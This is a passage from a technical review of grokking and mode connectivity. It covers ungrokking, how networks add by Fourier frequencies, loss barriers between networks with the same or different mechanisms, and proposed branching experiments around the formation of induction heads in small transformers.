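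A larger kick can have a more lasting effect. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports that on SCAN, a task that requires translating commands into sequences of actions, mild noise made networks grok sooner, but a network given one large kick did not grok within the training budget. The authors say the kick pushed the network out of the generalizing solution's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training leads to that solution. However, the accuracy curve would look the same if the kick had only caused a long delay. On modular arithmetic, mild noise had no effect, so sensitivity to it depends on the task.

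*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) reports that transformers still generalized after two of their eight attention heads were reset to random values, typically 1,000 to 2,000 iterations into training. Interpolating between a reset network and an untouched copy would help show whether the reset network recovered its accuracy by relearning the same solution or by finding a different one.

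*The Order Is The Message* (2026) attributes the whole grokking delay in its experiment to the order of the examples. The authors conjecture that random ordering keeps the network near its memorized solution until the surrounding barrier has eroded enough for the same randomness to push it over. If that were right, siblings with different data orders should leave the memorizing region at different times, and there should be a barrier between the plateau checkpoint and its generalizing descendants. This can't explain grokking in general, because the networks of Nanda and colleagues, and those in Lin and Wang's main tasks, grokked under full-batch training, which has no ordering noise.

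### Runs continued after grokking

Other researchers have continued training networks that had already generalized, most often on different data. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) did this in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* and found that grokking can be undone. They started from a theory about two kinds of circuit, or internal mechanisms that turn inputs into answers. One kind memorizes the training examples and the other computes the general rule. Weight decay favors the circuit that gives more confident answers for the same total size of weights, which they call the more efficient one.

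A memorizing circuit has to store more with every additional training example, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows. A generalizing circuit stays equally efficient, because new examples already follow its rule. So there should be a critical training set size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. Above that size, weight decay favors the generalizing circuit and the network groks. If a network that has grokked continues training on a set below the critical size, weight decay should favor the memorizing circuit.

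To test this, Varma and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 until it generalized perfectly. They then continued training on smaller subsets of the data, varying the subset size and the strength of weight decay. Below a certain subset size, the final test accuracy dropped sharply from very high to near zero. The accuracy curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided, as the theory predicts, because the strength affects how fast the network changes but not which circuit is more efficient. Varma and colleagues found the same behavior on other tasks and named it ungrokking.

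A grokked network can ungrok, leaving its solution even though it makes no mistakes on the examples it is training on. The grokked network and its ungrokked descendant both fit the reduced training set, so one could test whether the network left the linearly connected region by interpolating between the two and looking for a barrier in training loss on that set. The published accuracy curves can't show this, or whether siblings that ungrok under different SGD noise end up connected.

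Training sets near the critical size may also be the most promising place to look for siblings that split. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from scratch on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six settled at middling test accuracy, which they call semi-grokking, and many others stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing. Because the two circuits are so evenly matched at these sizes, a small difference in noise might decide which one a sibling ends up using. The experiment would also take a lot of compute, since evenly matched circuits could make siblings take very different amounts of time to settle.

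The choice of which examples to keep can matter as much as the number kept. Tian and colleagues trained transformers on half of the addition table modulo 97. The networks grokked when that half was chosen at random. When the split kept both members of every mirrored pair, such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, in the same half, validation accuracy stayed low in all ten repetitions, even with a training set of the same size. A random half contains at least one member of about 75% of the mirrored pairs, while the restricted half contains members of only 50%. These networks trained without weight decay, so the result doesn't directly test the efficiency theory. Still, experiments that branch a grokked network onto smaller subsets should keep track of the mirrored pairs, because otherwise two subsets of equal size may have different effects.

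Changing weight decay after grokking seems to matter less than changing the data. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) continued training a grokked network under four weight-decay settings on Dyck, a bracket-matching task. Removing weight decay lowered accuracy by only 0.009. Moving the weights along several directions hardly changed the outputs, which suggests a wide valley around the solution. Weight decay or a similar pressure may therefore be needed to reach a general solution, as it was for the networks of Nanda and colleagues, but not to keep it, although the two results come from different tasks. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that in addition modulo 31, the solution came to use fewer of the network's units during the delay and changed little after grokking.

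Without weight decay, the generalizing solution may not last. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes networks that generalized and then lost much of their test accuracy after around ten million steps on the same training set. The authors call this anti-grokking, a term that Tian and colleagues use for runs that never generalize. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) reports the same collapse in a version of GPT-2 set up to grok, and finds in a smaller network that weight decay reduces the collapse without eliminating it. T therefore also matters after the transition in a sibling experiment, because two siblings that are connected soon after grokking could separate again during a later collapse.

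Language models can also lose rules during ordinary pretraining, without any change in the kind of text they see. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) reports that this happens when examples of a rule are rare and a more frequent competing pattern displaces it, so one can predict which rules will be lost from how often they occur in the training text. The researchers tried to reverse the loss by adding matching examples back at up to three times the strength. The model's internal preference for the rule recovered modestly, but the behavior did not return, even when they supplied all the extra examples before the collapse. The researchers interpret this as a sign that training selects early which rules will survive. This resembles early commitment, but the failed recovery shows only that the doses they tried were insufficient. To show that the outcome was already settled, they would need to branch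 the model before the collapse and find that siblings with different data orders lose the same rules.

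## Whether networks joined by a low-loss path compute the answer in the same way

A loss barrier depends only on how well mixtures of two networks' weights perform, so it doesn't directly show how either network reaches its answers. Two networks might have no barrier between them and still work differently, or work alike and still have a large barrier. Modular addition is a good task for studying both cases because researchers know in detail how a grokked network does it.

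### How a grokked network adds

In the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, which adds by rotations around a circle, each number becomes an angle. On a clock with $p$ hours, the angle for a number $a$ is $2\pi k a/p$, where the frequency $k$ is how many full turns the angle makes as $a$ runs once around the clock. The network then adds in three steps:

1. It represents $a$ and $b$ by the cosines and sines of their angles.
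2. It combines these with trigonometric identities into the cosine and sine of the angle for $a+b$.
3. It scores every candidate answer $c$ by $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct sum.

The clock's wrap-around needs no special treatment, because a full turn leaves an angle's cosine and sine unchanged.

A single frequency separates the answers poorly. With 113 hours, the correct answer scores 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores 0.9985, so the network added up the scores from its five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, which is 16 hours off, scores about 2.6.

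Removing any one of these five frequencies from the network's outputs raised its loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only these five lowered the loss by 70%.

These five frequencies are not special. There are 56 possible frequencies, since $k$ and $113-k$ give the same cosines, and networks that start from different random weights generally learn different ones.

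### Why reordering units cannot change a frequency

Suppose one unit responds to the input $a$ with strength $\cos(2\pi k a/p)$. Its incoming weights are then a list of $p$ numbers, one for each possible input. With a seven-hour clock, the lists for two frequencies are:

| Input $a$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit with $k=1$ | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
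| Unit with $k=2$ | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

Reordering the units swaps whole rows, so a network whose units all have $k=1$ still has only $k=1$ rows afterwards. Turning the first row into the second would require reordering the columns, which means renaming the inputs.

The second row is the first row read at $2a$ instead of $a$. A network that renames every number $a$ as $2a$ still adds correctly, because $2a+2b=2(a+b)$. Two networks with different frequencies can therefore give the same answers by closely analogous methods. But the order of the inputs and outputs is fixed, so permutation alignment can't turn one network into the other.

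More general changes to the hidden units don't help either. Cosines of two different frequencies are uncorrelated over a full cycle, so no linear mixture of $k=1$ units produces a $k=2$ unit.

### Barriers with the same frequencies, and different frequencies without a barrier

The structure of a single unit shows how two networks' frequencies may not predict whether a loss barrier separates them. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with one layer of 512 hidden units on the complete table for addition modulo 23. Each unit settled on one frequency. Its incoming weights followed $\cos(\omega j+\varphi)$, where $\omega = 2\pi k/p$ for frequency $k$ and modulus $p = 23$, and $\varphi$ is a shift called the phase. Its outgoing weights followed $\cos(\omega j + 2\varphi)$, with twice the phase.

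The doubling has a purpose. If a unit squares its input, which is the simplified version that the theory in the paper mostly uses, its contribution to the score of $c$ for the sum $x+y$ is proportional to

$$\cos^2\!\Big(\frac{\omega(x-y)}{2}\Big)\cos\big(\omega(x+y-c)\big) + \text{terms that depend on } \varphi.$$

The first part favors the correct answer. The remaining terms are noise that cancels when units sharing a frequency have phases spread evenly around the circle. The trained network's phases were spread almost evenly.

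Now turn every unit's phase by the same angle, keeping the doubling intact. Only the noise terms change, and they cancel anyway, so the loss stays constant throughout the turn. This gives a curved path along which every network computes exactly the same answers. The straight line between the start and the end of the path is different. If the total turn is $\Delta$, the useful part of the score at the midpoint shrinks by a factor of

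$$\cos^2(\Delta/2)\,\cos\Delta.$$

For a turn of 20 degrees, the midpoint keeps 91% of the score. For a quarter turn, the midpoint's outgoing weights are all zero, so every answer gets the same score. In arithmetic modulo 113, the loss is then 4.7, the same as for guessing. The barrier is this large even though the two endpoints use the same frequencies in the same way.

Alignment can remove this barrier. If eight units have phases 45 degrees apart, a quarter turn gives each unit the phase another unit had before, so the turned network is a reordering of the original.

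Conversely, two networks that share no frequency can have almost no barrier between them. Suppose both have ReLU units and no biases, and in each, half the units have weights of zero. The first network uses frequencies 14 and 35 in the first half of its units, and the second uses 41 and 52 in the second half. At the midpoint, each active unit's incoming and outgoing weights are halved, so the scores are a quarter of the sum of the two networks' scores. If each network scores the correct answer at least 20 points above every other, the midpoint network scores it at least 10 points above, and its loss is at most about 0.005.

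Trained networks may not have that much unused capacity. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, 433 of the 512 units each had most of their activity explained by a single frequency. Still, we can't tell which frequencies two siblings use from whether there is a loss barrier between them.

### Curved paths between grokked networks

Tian and colleagues looked for curved paths between real networks. They trained pairs of two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97, each starting from different random weights, and ran a search algorithm that moves one network towards the other a layer at a time while keeping the loss low. Along the whole path, the loss stayed below 0.0015 and accuracy above 99.85%, or at most 14 wrong answers across all 9,409 sums. Ten repetitions gave nearly the same result. Tian and colleagues conjecture that all networks with a loss this low form one connected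 region.

This doesn't show that any of the pairs are linearly connected, because the algorithm can bend the path wherever the straight line would run into high loss, as the turning phases did above. Tian and colleagues did not report the loss on the straight line or compare the endpoints' frequencies. If the endpoints use different frequencies, then a network can exchange one set for another along the path while still answering almost every sum correctly.

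For siblings that branch on the grokking plateau, a curved path of low training loss is little evidence that they compute the answer in the same way. Training loss is already low at the branch point and mostly stays low afterward, so a path that follows one sibling's training run back to the shared checkpoint and then the other's run forward has low training loss, apart from brief spikes. This path exists whether or not the siblings reached the same solution. A straight line between them is more informative because the loss along it may not stay low.

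Tian and colleagues use the idea of connected regions to explain grokking. In their account, the training examples and the unseen examples each define a region of weights with low loss. A network groks when it first enters the region for the training examples and only later reaches the part where the two regions overlap. They therefore predicted that the choice of training examples could keep a network from reaching the overlap, and this happened when they kept mirrored pairs such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 together.

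The failure is gradual. Grokking was still incomplete when 70% of the mirrored pairs stayed together, and it returned at 60%. Tian and colleagues explain this by coverage, the share of mirrored pairs with at least one member in the training set:

| Training set | Coverage | Did the network grok? |
|---|---|---|
| Random 40% of the table | 0.637 | Not completely |
| Half of the table, 70% of pairs together | 0.648 | Not completely |
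| Half of the table, 60% of pairs together | 0.680 | Yes |
| Random 45% of the table | 0.695 | Yes |

Coverage therefore predicts the outcome better than the number of examples does. With all pairs kept together, coverage is about the same as for a random 30% of the table. The networks of Nanda and colleagues did grok on a random 30%, but they were trained with strong weight decay. The threshold probably depends on the training recipe as well as the examples, although the two set-ups also differ in other ways.

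Some frequencies still stood out in the weights of the failed networks, though much less sharply than in a grokked network. A few strong frequencies in a sibling's weights are therefore not enough to conclude that it has learned to add.

### The claim that a barrier means different mechanisms

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) conjecture in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* that two well-trained networks must use different mechanisms if no straight low-loss line joins them, even after allowing for symmetries such as reordering neurons.

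They define a mechanism in terms of what in the input affects the network's loss. They treat each input as built from independent attributes, such as the shape of an object and the background behind it. An intervention changes one attribute without changing the correct label. A network is invariant to the intervention if its loss does not rise, and two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same interventions.

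For modular addition, this definition is very coarse. The natural attributes are $a$ and $b$. Replacing $a$ with a random number and keeping the old answer as the label raises the loss of every network that adds, whatever its frequencies, so all grokked networks are mechanistically similar. A network that has only memorized its training pairs is also similar to them if one measures the loss on those pairs. Distinguishing it from grokked networks requires another attribute, such as the order of the two numbers, because a memorizing network that saw 3 + 5 may fail on 5 + 3.

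Taken literally, the conjecture implies that a straight low-loss path can join any two grokked networks once one accounts for symmetries, even if the networks share no frequency. A loss barrier that remained between two such networks after alignment would be a counterexample, if one could rule out that the alignment had failed.

Lubana and colleagues added a small box to CIFAR-10 images, placing it so that its position gave away the correct category. Networks trained on these images relied on the box, while networks trained on ordinary images ignored it. Straight lines between the two kinds of network crossed a loss barrier, even after permutation alignment, but low-loss parabolic paths joined them. Networks along these paths responded differently when the box moved or disappeared, so a low-loss path did not preserve the mechanism.

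They also trained networks that relied on the box for another 100 epochs on images without it, then compared each network with its earlier self, which is closer to comparing a checkpoint with its descendant. At small and medium learning rates, the network usually stayed linearly connected to its earlier self and went on relying on the box. At a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the network stopped relying on the box. The same happened at every learning rate when the box had perfectly predicted the category, because the network had learned nothing else it could use.

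Finally, they turned the conjecture into a training method that retrains the network on 2,500 clean images while raising the loss on the straight line back to the original network. The method also makes the network's internal responses to images with and without the box more similar. The table gives accuracy in percent when 60% of the original training images had a box.

| Test images | Ordinary retraining | Full method | Without the barrier term |
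|---|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7 | 74.1 | 75.8 |
| Box in the correct position | 98.4 | 71.5 | 93 |
| Box in a random position | 23.6 | 73.4 | 69.3 |
| Correct box on a random image | 83.4 | 8.8 | 24.4 |

After ordinary retraining, the network still used the box to answer, so it scored 83.4% on images whose content was random. The full method reduced this score to about chance. Most of the improvement occurred even without the barrier term (last column), but adding the term removed much of the remaining reliance on the box. This is moderately good evidence that forcing a barrier helps change what a network relies on.

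### Problems with the proofs

The paper's theory is weaker than its experiments. Besides the conjecture, Lubana and colleagues state as a proposition that a continuous low-loss path joins any two networks with different mechanisms if the networks are large enough. Their proof applies a 2021 theorem by Simsek and colleagues, which states that all zero-loss solutions are connected once each layer has one more unit than it needs.

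One objection is that this theorem assumes that the smallest network able to reach zero loss has only one solution, up to reordering, so there are no two different mechanisms to connect. The objection seems correct. The paper states the theorem without this assumption, but the proof relies on it to place all zero-loss solutions on a single connected surface. The assumption can also fail for modular addition. If the smallest network that adds uses only some of the frequencies, renaming the numbers gives another solution of the same size with other frequencies, and no reordering turns one into the other.

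The paper also cites a 2019 result by Nguyen that may be enough to establish the proposition. On one reading, the result requires a layer with two units for every training example. For the training set of Nanda and colleagues, that would be about 7,700 units, and their network had 512. So the proposition may hold for extremely wide networks, but we can infer little from its proof about the networks in the experiments.

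The objection does not affect the conjecture about straight lines, because the proposition concerns paths of any shape. The conjecture is that a barrier between two networks implies that they use different mechanisms. But the theorem that the paper offers in support concerns the converse, and neither statement follows from the other. The theorem shows, for a simplified network, that two networks relying on features of different complexity cannot be linearly connected.

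Lubana and colleagues acknowledge exceptions even in the direction that the theorem covers. In a linear model, any two solutions can be averaged regardless of how they work. In Musat's two-weight network, for example, the training loss is zero all the way from the memorizing solution to the adding one.

If a barrier between siblings remains after alignment, that is a good reason to look for a difference in mechanism, and the image experiments suggest that there will often be one. A barrier of zero is weaker evidence that the mechanisms match.

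### The same features in different encodings

Two networks can also learn the same features but store them differently. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) compared networks that grokked with networks that learned steadily. They trained networks with one hidden layer on 70% of the table for addition modulo 113, varying only the scale of the initial random weights. Larger initial weights led to grokking, while with smaller ones training and test accuracy rose at about the same time.

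To measure how strongly a unit concentrates on one frequency, they transformed its weights into frequency components $\tilde W_\nu$ and computed the inverse participation ratio:

$$\mathrm{IPR} = \frac{\sum_\nu |\tilde W_\nu|^4}{\big(\sum_\nu |\tilde W_\nu|^2\big)^2}.$$

The ratio is 1 if all the weight is in one component, 1/2 if two components share it equally, and below 0.01 if it is spread evenly over 113. A unit that uses the sine and cosine of a single frequency should score around 1/2. The average was 0.43 for the grokked networks and 0.53 for the steadily trained ones, so Manning-Coe and colleagues conclude that both kinds learn the same features.

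"The same features" here means that each unit concentrates on one frequency. The ratio does not depend on which frequency, so two networks with no frequency in common could both score 0.5. The result is evidence that the networks share a method, but not that they share a solution in the sense that matters for averaging.

The encodings did differ. Manning-Coe and colleagues set growing fractions of each layer's smallest weights to zero and tracked how fast accuracy fell. Among the steadily trained networks, smaller initial weights made the final network easier to compress but raised its training loss. Among the grokked networks, the initial scale made no difference. With ten times more weight decay and small initial weights, they could remove 95% of a steadily trained network's weights with a 5% drop in accuracy. But the average ratio fell by nearly a factor of ten in that extreme regime,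 so the single-frequency structure was breaking down.

The advantage of steady training also depends on the recipe, since it disappeared when the batch size rose from 64 to 200. Pruning the siblings could still show a difference that comparing their frequencies and measuring the loss barrier between them would miss.

### When a network settles on its frequencies

If siblings from one checkpoint always end with the same frequencies, those frequencies were probably already fixed at that checkpoint. The existing evidence on when they become fixed is indirect. Nanda and colleagues deleted the five final frequencies from the outputs of earlier checkpoints, and also tried keeping only those five. With only those five kept, the loss began to fall while the ordinary test loss was still flat, which suggests that the eventual frequencies were already contributing during the plateau.

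The five frequencies were identified in the finished network and then traced back through training. This shows when those frequencies started to matter, but not whether others were developing alongside them. Perhaps eight were growing at epoch 3,000 and three later disappeared. The embedding, the transformer's first table of weights, did contain a sixth strong frequency that later layers barely used. It could be left over from such a larger set, though nobody has checked. The weights also became much more concentrated on a few frequencies only after epoch 9,400, when the memorized solution was disappearing.

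The theory of He and colleagues suggests that the random initial weights largely determine which frequency comes to dominate each unit, before training begins. They analyze training with infinitely small steps and prove that frequencies compete within each unit. The frequency with the largest initial strength and the best match between incoming and outgoing phases grows exponentially faster than the others. They describe grokking as starting with a perturbed version of the same competition, after which weight decay removes the leftover noise and sharpens the frequencies.

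If this carries over to ordinary grokking runs, siblings should use the same frequencies even when they branch at the start of the plateau. But the analysis leaves out SGD noise, and the main experiments trained on the whole table, so they had no plateau. The 512 units also covered all 11 frequencies available modulo 23, so training determined only which frequency each unit learned, not which frequencies the network used.

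The training recipe can also affect which frequencies a network uses. *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports that, on addition modulo 31, a network trained with a modified learning rule spread its dependence over more frequencies than a reference network did.

This kind of progress doesn't have to occur in every task. Manning-Coe and colleagues found that units concentrated steadily on their frequencies during the plateau in modular addition. In their second task, the network classified 16-by-16 grids of up and down arrows as ordered or disordered. The finished network relied on the grid's energy, the number of neighboring pairs that point in opposite directions. But its representation of the energy did not improve during the plateau, and weight decay dominated the movement of the weights. A sibling experiment on that task could find that the outcome was settled early without any visible sign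 inside the network.

### Measurements that would date the choice

None of these studies branched a grokking run and compared the siblings' frequencies. To do so, an experimenter would branch a run at several points on the plateau, let the siblings generalize, and then measure three quantities besides the barrier.

The most direct test is to compare the frequencies each sibling uses. If siblings picked five of the 56 frequencies independently and at random, they would have none in common about 61% of the time, and would pick the same five about once in 3.8 million pairs. A perfect match would be strong evidence that the choice came before the branch point. Real networks may favor some frequencies, so it's worth making the same comparison between networks from unrelated random starts. The experimenter should also record which unit carries which frequency, because siblings that use the same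 frequencies in different units need to be aligned before one can interpret a loss barrier between them.

A frequency may not matter even if its weights are strong, so the second measurement is the loss after removing one frequency at a time. This gives 56 losses for each sibling, and siblings with the same solution should have peaks at the same frequencies. *Grokking Can Be Steered* includes a useful control. It ranks frequencies by the strength of the first layer's weights, without using any data, and compares removing the top few with removing the same number at random, averaged over 20 draws. The experimenter could also run the removal test on the midpoint between two siblings to find which frequencies still matter after averaging.

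The third measurement is disagreement on unseen sums. Once both siblings answer everything correctly, disagreement is zero and Fort and colleagues' function-space distance is undefined, but the siblings can still be compared by their loss on each sum. In the formula for a squaring unit, the factor $\cos^2(\omega(x-y)/2)$ weakens the signal for certain differences between the two numbers, and those differences depend on the frequency. Two networks that add perfectly but use different frequencies should therefore be least confident on different sums. This pattern may be less clear in a transformer, but checking for it only requires evaluating each sibling once on the whole table.

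Combining these measurements with the barrier would distinguish cases that Lin and Wang's barriers cannot. Suppose siblings from epoch 2,000 end with different frequencies and a barrier that survives alignment, while siblings from epoch 6,000 share all five frequencies and have no barrier. The network's solution would then have become fixed between those two epochs, thousands of epochs before its test accuracy rose. If siblings from epoch 6,000 shared their frequencies but still had a barrier, the first thing to check would be whether their phases had diverged.

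## Branching runs before and after induction heads form

Induction heads form while a language model's training loss is still falling, so there is no long plateau to branch from as there is in grokking. They form within a short window, and the circuit has parts in two layers that can form at different times. To branch siblings before, during and after the change, an experimenter first has to find when each part forms.

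### Dating the parts of the circuit

An attention head gives each earlier token a score, and converts the scores into shares of attention that add up to one. Kazemian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Induction Heads*, write the score between position $n$ and an earlier position $n'$ as

$$s = \langle W_Q\,x_n,\; W_K\,x_{n'} \rangle,$$

the product of a query and a key. The vectors $x_n$ and $x_{n'}$ represent the two positions, and the matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are part of the head's weights.

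The induction head's match depends on a previous-token head in the first layer. In the sequence A B … A, a key computed from B alone does not match a query computed from A, so the previous-token head has to add to B's vector the information that A came before it.

Researchers find previous-token heads by measuring how much of a head's attention goes to the token just before the current one. For induction heads, Olsson and colleagues use a prefix-matching score. They feed the model a repeated sequence of random tokens and measure how much of the head's attention goes to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. Their definition also requires copying, meaning the head's output must make the attended token more likely.

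Two other signs come from the model as a whole. They are a jump in the in-context learning score, which is the gap in loss between the 50th and the 500th token, and a bump in the training loss, which Olsson and colleagues report is the only place where the loss curve is not convex. Both are easy to measure, but neither shows which heads are responsible. The score stays roughly constant after the jump, but Olsson and colleagues warn that the mechanisms behind it may still be changing. They had only about 15 checkpoints for their large models, so the evidence that the events coincide is weaker for those models.

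A model can also have several induction heads that form at different times. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) studied a two-layer transformer with eight heads per layer and about 3 million weights, trained on ordinary text for about 50,000 steps. The model first learned common token pairs, then longer combinations. It then developed previous-token heads, followed by induction heads.

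Two heads in the second layer became induction heads, one several thousand steps before the other. To isolate one head's contribution, Wang and colleagues replaced the other head's output with its average over the data and recalculated the in-context learning score at each checkpoint. The later head was more involved in repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters, as in computer code.

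Seeing events like these requires frequent checkpoints. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) first used the public checkpoints of Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights, but found them too widely spaced between steps 1,000 and 10,000. They retrained the model from scratch, saving it every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps. At each checkpoint they made small random changes to the weights and measured how closely the losses on different tokens rose and fell together. This correlation rose sharply for repeated tokens just after the heads' induction scores began to climb, but hardly changed for unrepeated tokens.

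This has several consequences for choosing branch points:

- The experimenter should train the parent run once with frequent checkpoints, score every head at every checkpoint, and only then choose where to branch. Lee and colleagues used a different data order and different hardware from the public run, so dates from their run may not apply to the public one.
- With the optimizer state, a 14-million-weight model takes about 170 megabytes per checkpoint, or 34 gigabytes for 200 checkpoints.
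- "After the transition" has to mean after the last induction head has formed. A branch point chosen from the loss bump could fall between two heads.
- The first signs can come much earlier than the jump. In the public Pythia checkpoints, the correlation between tokens in repeated patterns began to change at around step 128.

The time at which induction heads form needs to be measured, because a formula may not predict it accurately. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula to larger models. For the batches that Wang and colleagues used, 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens, it predicts that induction heads form after about 1,400 updates. But at step 8,500, the heads that would become induction heads were still helping to predict common combinations of tokens.

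### Whether the same heads take the role

A single arXiv search found no experiment that branches sibling runs before and after induction heads form, or that interpolates between such siblings, but it could easily have missed some. Kwok and colleagues measured stability while fine-tuning on a new task, not during pretraining, so their experiments don't cover this case. The closest evidence concerns which heads end up in the circuit when researchers train the same architecture several times.

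Wang and colleagues trained their model from four random seeds. In the table, 0:1 means the second head of the first layer, since layers and heads are both numbered from zero.

| Run | Previous-token heads | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 0:1 and 0:4 | 1:6 and 1:7 |
| Seed 2 | 0:1 | 1:0 |
| Seed 3 | 0:4 | 1:6 |
| Seed 4 | 0:0 and 0:3 | 1:1 and 1:3 |

The different positions mean little by themselves, because reordering the heads in a layer leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The different numbers of heads are more interesting, because reordering can't change how many induction heads a network has. However, these runs started from different weights, while sibling runs start from the same weights.

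Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, come closer to comparing siblings. They trained two-layer transformers on short sequences of two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a copy of one of the characters. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the network could answer reliably only by finding the matching character earlier in the sequence and copying its label. The network first learned to pick one of the two labels at random, which gave 50% accuracy. Accuracy stayed there for a while, then rose abruptly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

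They report "little to no differences" when they varied the seed that sets the data order. This suggests that the initial weights matter more than SGD noise, but the remark is a general summary of their findings and doesn't cover whether the same heads took the role each time.

In another experiment, Singh and colleagues trained the network with only one of its eight second-layer heads switched on, and repeated this for each head. Each head alone was enough for the network to learn the task, though it learned later than with all eight. So if siblings consistently used the same head, it would not be because only that head could do the task.

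Head 3, which learned fastest on its own, was also the first and strongest induction head to form in the full network. The heads may therefore be in a race, with the starting weights giving one a lead. Across five initializations, heads that learned quickly on their own tended to end up stronger, but this relationship was weaker than the one between a head's induction score and its accuracy.

How quickly each head formed by itself did not predict the order in which the later heads formed in the full network. Head 1 formed second in the full network, although it was the third slowest by itself. Sibling runs might therefore form the same first induction head but differ in the later ones, and the in-context learning score would not show that difference.

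### Supplying part of the circuit

Several experiments intervene in how the circuit forms. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could mix the key of a token with the key of the token before it:

$$k_j \;\rightarrow\; m\,k_j + (1-m)\,k_{j-1}.$$

The network learns the mixing weight $m$, between 0 and 1, for each head. This mixing replaces the previous-token head, which would otherwise require a first layer. With the change, even one-layer models became much better at using earlier text, and models with two or more layers did so earlier in training than usual. The timing of the transition therefore depends partly on how long the previous-token head takes to form.

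Singh and colleagues supplied parts of the circuit more directly, by clamping. During the whole of training, they replaced some of the network's internal signals with those of a perfect circuit and let the rest learn. They did this for a network with a single induction head:

| Part supplied from the start | What the training loss did |
|---|---|
| None | Long plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
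| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| The whole first-layer part | A sharper drop, about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label | Short plateau, then a drop of about 50,000 iterations |
| First-layer part and copying | Closer to a smooth exponential fall |
| Everything except copying | Smooth exponential fall |

They conclude that three parts interact: the first layer's work, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the answer. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that copying was easy. Which part delays the transition depends on the data. More kinds of character slowed the matching, and more possible labels slowed the copying.

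A small example shows why learning several parts together produces an abrupt change. Suppose each part is a single number, the network outputs their product $abc$, and the target is 1. With loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$, training increases $a$ at the rate $(1-abc)\,bc$. If all three numbers start at 0.1, the rate is about 0.01. If $c$ is 1 instead, the rate is about 0.1, and if $b$ and $c$ are both 1, it is 0.9. Each part grows slowly until the others are in place, and then all speed up together.

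"Between the two parts" can therefore mean at least two things. A checkpoint with a previous-token head may or may not have learned to copy. The copying score that Olsson and colleagues require can distinguish the two cases.

Another experiment by Singh and colleagues bears on how to compare siblings. They first tried freezing the first layer at the weights of a fully trained network. The second layer learned much faster when that network had started from the same initial weights as the one being trained than when it had started from different ones. All the frozen layers passed on information about the previous token, but they wrote it in different directions of the vector that the second layer reads. Singh and colleagues conclude that these directions depend on the initial weights.

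Sibling runs share an initialization, so their first layers may well write in similar directions even if the runs branch very early. Networks trained from different seeds don't share an initialization, so putting their heads in the same order may not be enough to average their weights successfully.

Lee and colleagues intervened at different times instead of in different parts of the model. They trained a transformer with 3 million weights for 15,000 steps and, in each of several runs, multiplied the loss on repeated patterns by four during one 500-step window. The runs had the same initial weights and data order, so they were identical until the window opened and were in effect siblings that branched at different steps.

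In the unmodified run, induction heads formed at around step 7,000. Putting extra weight on repeated patterns between steps 4,000 and 4,500, or 5,000 and 5,500, made the heads form earlier, in the best case at about step 5,000. In the earliest windows, the same change delayed the heads or prevented stable ones from forming. When it was applied between steps 2,000 and 2,500, the heads formed at about the same time as in the unmodified run.

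The early failures are evidence against the outcome being fixed from the first steps. But Lee and colleagues describe only one run per window and don't mention comparing the results with ordinary training noise. If a new data order alone can move the heads' formation by a thousand steps, part of the pattern could be chance, even though the intervention caused each difference. They also plot only the highest-scoring head in each run, so the results don't show whether the same head took the role each time. They don't interpolate between the runs.

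### A toy calculation of averaging misplaced heads

Although the position of a head within its layer, its slot, is arbitrary, it matters greatly for averaging. Suppose two siblings have the same induction circuit in different slots. For any one slot, the midpoint network uses the average of the two siblings' query weights and the average of their key weights. The score is a product of the two, so it expands into four terms:

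$$s_{\text{mid}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\big(s_{11} + s_{12} + s_{21} + s_{22}\big),$$

where $s_{12}$, for example, combines the first sibling's query weights with the second sibling's key weights. This assumes that both heads receive the same inputs.

If the two siblings have identical heads in that slot, all four terms are equal and the score is unchanged. If the second sibling's slot contributes nothing, only $s_{11}$ remains, and the score falls to a quarter of its original value. The softmax then magnifies the drop. Suppose the correct token has a score of 8 and 99 other tokens have scores of 0. The correct token's share of attention is $e^8/(e^8+99)$, or 0.97. If its score falls to 2, its share is $e^2/(e^2+99)$, or 0.07.

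| Heads in the slot | Score at the midpoint | Attention to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| Identical in both siblings | 8 | 0.97 |
| Induction head in one, nothing in the other | 2 | 0.07 |
| Same head, but with the signs of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ flipped in one | 0 | 0.01 |

Averaging also halves each of the two matrices a head copies through, so the head copies at a quarter of its original strength. The midpoint network has two of these weakened heads, one in each slot, and together they deliver less than 4% of the original copying signal. The barrier would therefore be large even though the two siblings compute the same function.

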